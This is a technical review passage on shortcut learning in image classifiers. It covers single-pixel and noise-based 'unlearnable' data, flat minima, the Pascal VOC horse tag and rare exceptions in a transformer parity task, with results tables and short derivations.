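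An untrained network does much better than chance here because even random filters preserve some information about the picture. The network trained with the pixel scores almost 12 points higher, so it had learned some useful features that its original last layer did not use. But its 47.70% is far below a normally trained network's score, so most of the useful features were probably missing.

Small differences in the table mean little, because choosing the best of many saved versions favours the trained networks, and elsewhere in the paper the untrained network's accuracy is about 40%. The method is a better test of what a network has learned than a practical way to use altered data. Training a whole network on 10,000 clean images gives 84.30% accuracy, though that is twice as many clean images as the method uses.

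The results depend on what the network has to learn to fit the altered images. With adversarial noise, the network learns useful features but connects them to the wrong labels. The features kept improving throughout training, and a new last layer can connect them to the right labels.

Random and autoregressive noise contain no useful information about the objects. Networks trained on them learned about the objects during the first few passes, then lost much of that knowledge as they adapted to the noise. Error-minimizing noise leaves almost no loss to correct, so training does little to teach the network about the objects, even early on. Single-pixel data falls between these cases, perhaps because the network takes slightly longer to find the pixel.

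Wu and colleagues compared the first-layer outputs of a network trained on clean images with those of a network trained on images marked with a single pixel. The second network's outputs were weaker and preserved less of the object. This also suggests that features are missing, but the comparison was visual and used a few images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues didn't test CUDA, so it is unclear how much of its effect comes from unused features.

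### Larger networks

More capacity doesn't make a network learn the missing features, as the separate results for Wu and colleagues' six WideResNets show:

| Weights | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.37 million | 21.20% |
| 1.47 million | 14.74% |
| 5.85 million | 21.75% |
| 23.36 million | 18.01% |
| 93.35 million | 15.36% |
| 145.84 million | 18.04% |

The largest network has almost 400 times as many weights as the smallest but scored three points lower. The variation between sizes may be due to chance, since each size has only one result. A large network has enough capacity to learn both the pixel rule and features of the objects, but once it has learned the pixel rule, learning about the objects barely reduces the training loss.

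### Flat minima

The loss surface shows how the training loss changes with the network's weights. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and researchers often take this as a sign that a network will generalise. The usual argument works even with a single weight. Suppose the training loss near its minimum is ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. If the test loss has the same shape but its minimum is a distance s away, the extra test loss is

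$$\tfrac{1}{2} h s^2$$

With s = 0.1, this is 0.005 for a flat minimum with h = 1, but 0.5 for a sharp one with h = 100.

Wu and colleagues plotted the loss surface of ResNet-18 and found that it was much flatter after training on marked images than after training on clean ones. Removing the pixel changes the loss surface completely instead of shifting it slightly, so flatness on marked images doesn't show that a network will do well on clean ones. Flatness could still predict performance on new images that have the pixel, so the result doesn't refute the narrower claim that it predicts performance on data from the same source.

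Flatness may also simply reflect confidence. The curvature of the logistic loss with respect to the margin m is

$$\sigma(m)\,(1-\sigma(m)), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the margin is about 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Any cue that lets a network classify its training images very confidently will therefore tend to flatten the loss surface. Wu and colleagues suggest that a flat minimum is harder to escape, but the training loss is already near zero, so little would drive the network away from the minimum anyway.

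Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, measured flatness one layer at a time. For layer l with weights θ_l, they searched for the small change v that altered the training loss most:

$$\max_{\|v\| \le \epsilon} \left| L(\theta_l + v) - L(\theta_l) \right|$$

They counted the parameters for which this value exceeded a threshold, then divided by the count for a network trained on clean images. A ratio below 1 means that the network is flatter than the clean one. These are their results for ResNet-18:

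| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Ratio | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.11% | 1 | 69.13% | 1 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 26.52% | 0.187 | 1.20% | 0.011 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 11.98% | 0.157 | 3.30% | 1.430 |
| Synthetic separable noise | 10.23% | 0.343 | 4.40% | 1.796 |
| Adversarial noise | 29.85% | 1.639 | 1.20% | 2.269 |

The network trained on single-pixel data was flatter than the one trained on clean data on CIFAR-10 but sharper on ImageNet-100, and its clean accuracy collapsed in both cases. On ImageNet-100, error-minimizing and adversarial noise gave the same accuracy but very different ratios. By this measure, flatness doesn't predict clean accuracy.

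Ye and colleagues also report ratios below 1 for single-pixel data on three other networks, but they seem to have divided by the clean count for ResNet-18. Dividing by each network's own clean count, as their definition requires, gives 1.64 for ResNet-50 and 2.36 for a vision transformer.

Ye and colleagues also trained networks on several tasks at once: classifying the scene, estimating depth, finding distinctive points and dividing the picture into regions. They used altered images from Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, and found that the alterations, including One-Pixel Shortcut, did little harm. They attribute this partly to conflicts between the tasks. A simpler reason is that a mark that identifies a kitchen doesn't indicate how far away each part of the kitchen is. The network still has to learn depth, like anything else the mark can't predict, from the picture itself, and the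 features it learns may help with the other tasks.

### Images without the cue

More training images don't help if they all have the cue, as the compression account also implies. Even a small share of clean images makes a large difference, however. Sadasivan and colleagues blurred different shares of the CIFAR-10 training set and compared ResNet-18 networks trained on all the images with networks trained only on the clean ones:

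| Share of images blurred | All images | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.66% | 94.66% |
| 20% | 93.28% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 91.34% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 89.91% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 85.61% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 18.48% | (none) |

Accuracy falls by nine points as the share of blurred images rises from 0% to 80%, then by another 67 points as it rises to 100%. The network can't use a planted blur to classify clean images, so the loss on those images stays high until the network learns about the objects.

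When 80% of the training images were blurred, those 40,000 images raised accuracy by 1.31 points. The same number of clean images would have raised it by 10.36 points, about eight times as much. Blurred images are therefore nearly useless to someone who also has clean ones, but they don't stop a network from learning from the clean ones.

The proportion of altered images within each class matters more than the proportion across the whole dataset. In Huang and colleagues' face-recognition trial, the model did not learn to recognise people whose pictures all had the noise, even though it also trained on clean pictures of other people.

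### A tag on a fifth of the horses

Natural cues often cover only part of a class. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined classifiers trained on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a tag naming their source in the lower left corner. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a classifier's output among the pixels of an image:

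$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Here f(x) is the output, such as the score for "horse", and R_p is the part assigned to pixel p.

One classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image's local details as a list of statistics. On tagged horse pictures, its score came mainly from the tag. Removing the tag weakened the "horse" prediction considerably, and adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

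Most horse pictures have no tag, so the classifier also had to learn other cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its relevance maps and found that it sometimes relied on the horse and rider, or on hurdles and other signs of riding. Removing every tag could lower its accuracy on horses by only about 20 points, even if it used nothing but the tag on tagged pictures. The test pictures had the same tags, so normal testing didn't reveal the problem. A natural shortcut like this does less damage than a planted pixel but is harder to notice.

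Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a pretrained deep network that they had fine-tuned on Pascal VOC. Cutting out the tag hardly affected its prediction for horses, but the network used a different shortcut for aeroplanes. The researchers had padded the pictures to make them square, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

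Deep networks can also learn the horse tag, so the pretrained network's resistance to it is not general. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a detector trained to treat ImageNet pictures as normal and Pascal VOC horses as unusual. It responded to the tag in some pictures and to bars and fences in others.

### When exceptions are rare

A cue can also be present but point to the wrong class. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) studied such exceptions with small transformers that had to report whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. It works for 4, 7, 12, 1, 8, because both the sum (32) and the largest number (12) are even. It fails for 3, 8, 11, 2, 6, because the sum (30) is even but the largest number (11) is odd.

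The shortcut gave the right answer for 50%, 70% or 90% of the 16,384 training examples. Chou and Hoang regularly tested the networks on 2,048 examples where the shortcut always failed, and counted a run as successful if the network got all of them right in at least one test. The table shows how many of 30 runs succeeded. An attention head is a part of a transformer that determines how much each number influences the others.

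| Network | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

The two-layer networks learned the true rule more often when the shortcut was more reliable. Chou and Hoang call their explanation shortcut saturation. Once a network handles the examples that fit the shortcut, the loss on those examples almost disappears, so the exceptions dominate the gradient. A second layer lets the network learn the true rule without first giving up the shortcut.

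Their evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the success rates. In the one-layer, one-head networks at 90%, the gradient from the exceptions was 8.8 times as large as the gradient from the other examples, yet these networks stayed stuck on the shortcut. If g_s is the average gradient from examples that fit the shortcut, g_e the average from the exceptions and r the share that fit, training stalls when the two groups cancel out:

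$$r\,g_s + (1-r)\,g_e = 0, \qquad \frac{|g_e|}{|g_s|} = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

For r = 0.9, the ratio is 9, so a stalled network would have a ratio near 9 whether or not the exceptions are about to change it. The ratio averaged 16.8 in the two-layer, two-head networks but varied widely. Chou and Hoang say they have not tested the cause directly.

Their task may also be unusually difficult. A shortcut that is right half the time provides no information, so the poor results at 50% suggest that these networks struggle to learn whether a sum is odd or even at all. In an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, all ten two-layer, two-head networks succeeded when the shortcut was right half the time. An unbalanced training set may mainly help a network start learning a hard problem.

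With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs succeeded at 90%, but only six kept the true rule. In a related task using remainders after division by three, a one-layer network did better than deeper ones.

The shortcut is always right in One-Pixel Shortcut and CUDA, a case Chou and Hoang didn't test. Because the training data has no exceptions, no example contradicts the cue once its loss has fallen. But exceptions don't guarantee that a network learns the intended rule. The linear model of Puli and colleagues, for example, memorised them instead.

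### Small classifiers and large pretrained models

Most of the networks given planted cues started from random weights and were trained on a single small dataset. Large pretrained models start with features that represent objects, and their training images come from many sources, so one cue is unlikely to appear throughout a class. Both differences should make test accuracy less likely to fall to chance.

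Li and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet made several kinds of faint noise less effective. During training, the pretrained ResNet-18's weights changed about as much on data with error-minimizing noise as on clean data, and its training and test accuracy rose together. The network was therefore adding to what it had learned about the objects in pretraining.

The benefit of pretraining depends on the task. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 37.55% accuracy with error-minimizing noise, compared with 90.96% on clean data. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, perhaps because ImageNet features are more useful for animals and vehicles than for digits.

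Wang, Ni and colleagues tested faint noise, as Li and colleagues did. Pretraining may therefore help less against single-pixel and blur-based data, both of which misled pretrained networks in earlier experiments.

Training on a million varied photographs doesn't prevent shortcuts either. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio found frequency shortcuts in networks trained on ImageNet, and these shortcuts were associated with lower accuracy on cartoons and other renditions.

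The swap test suggests that training strengthens whatever cue predicts the labels, and this probably applies to large models too. The near-total loss of clean accuracy depends much more on the cue appearing in every image of a class. A pretrained model is most likely to encounter such a cue when it is fine-tuned on a small dataset from one source, such as scans from a single hospital where every patient with a certain disease was scanned on the same machine.
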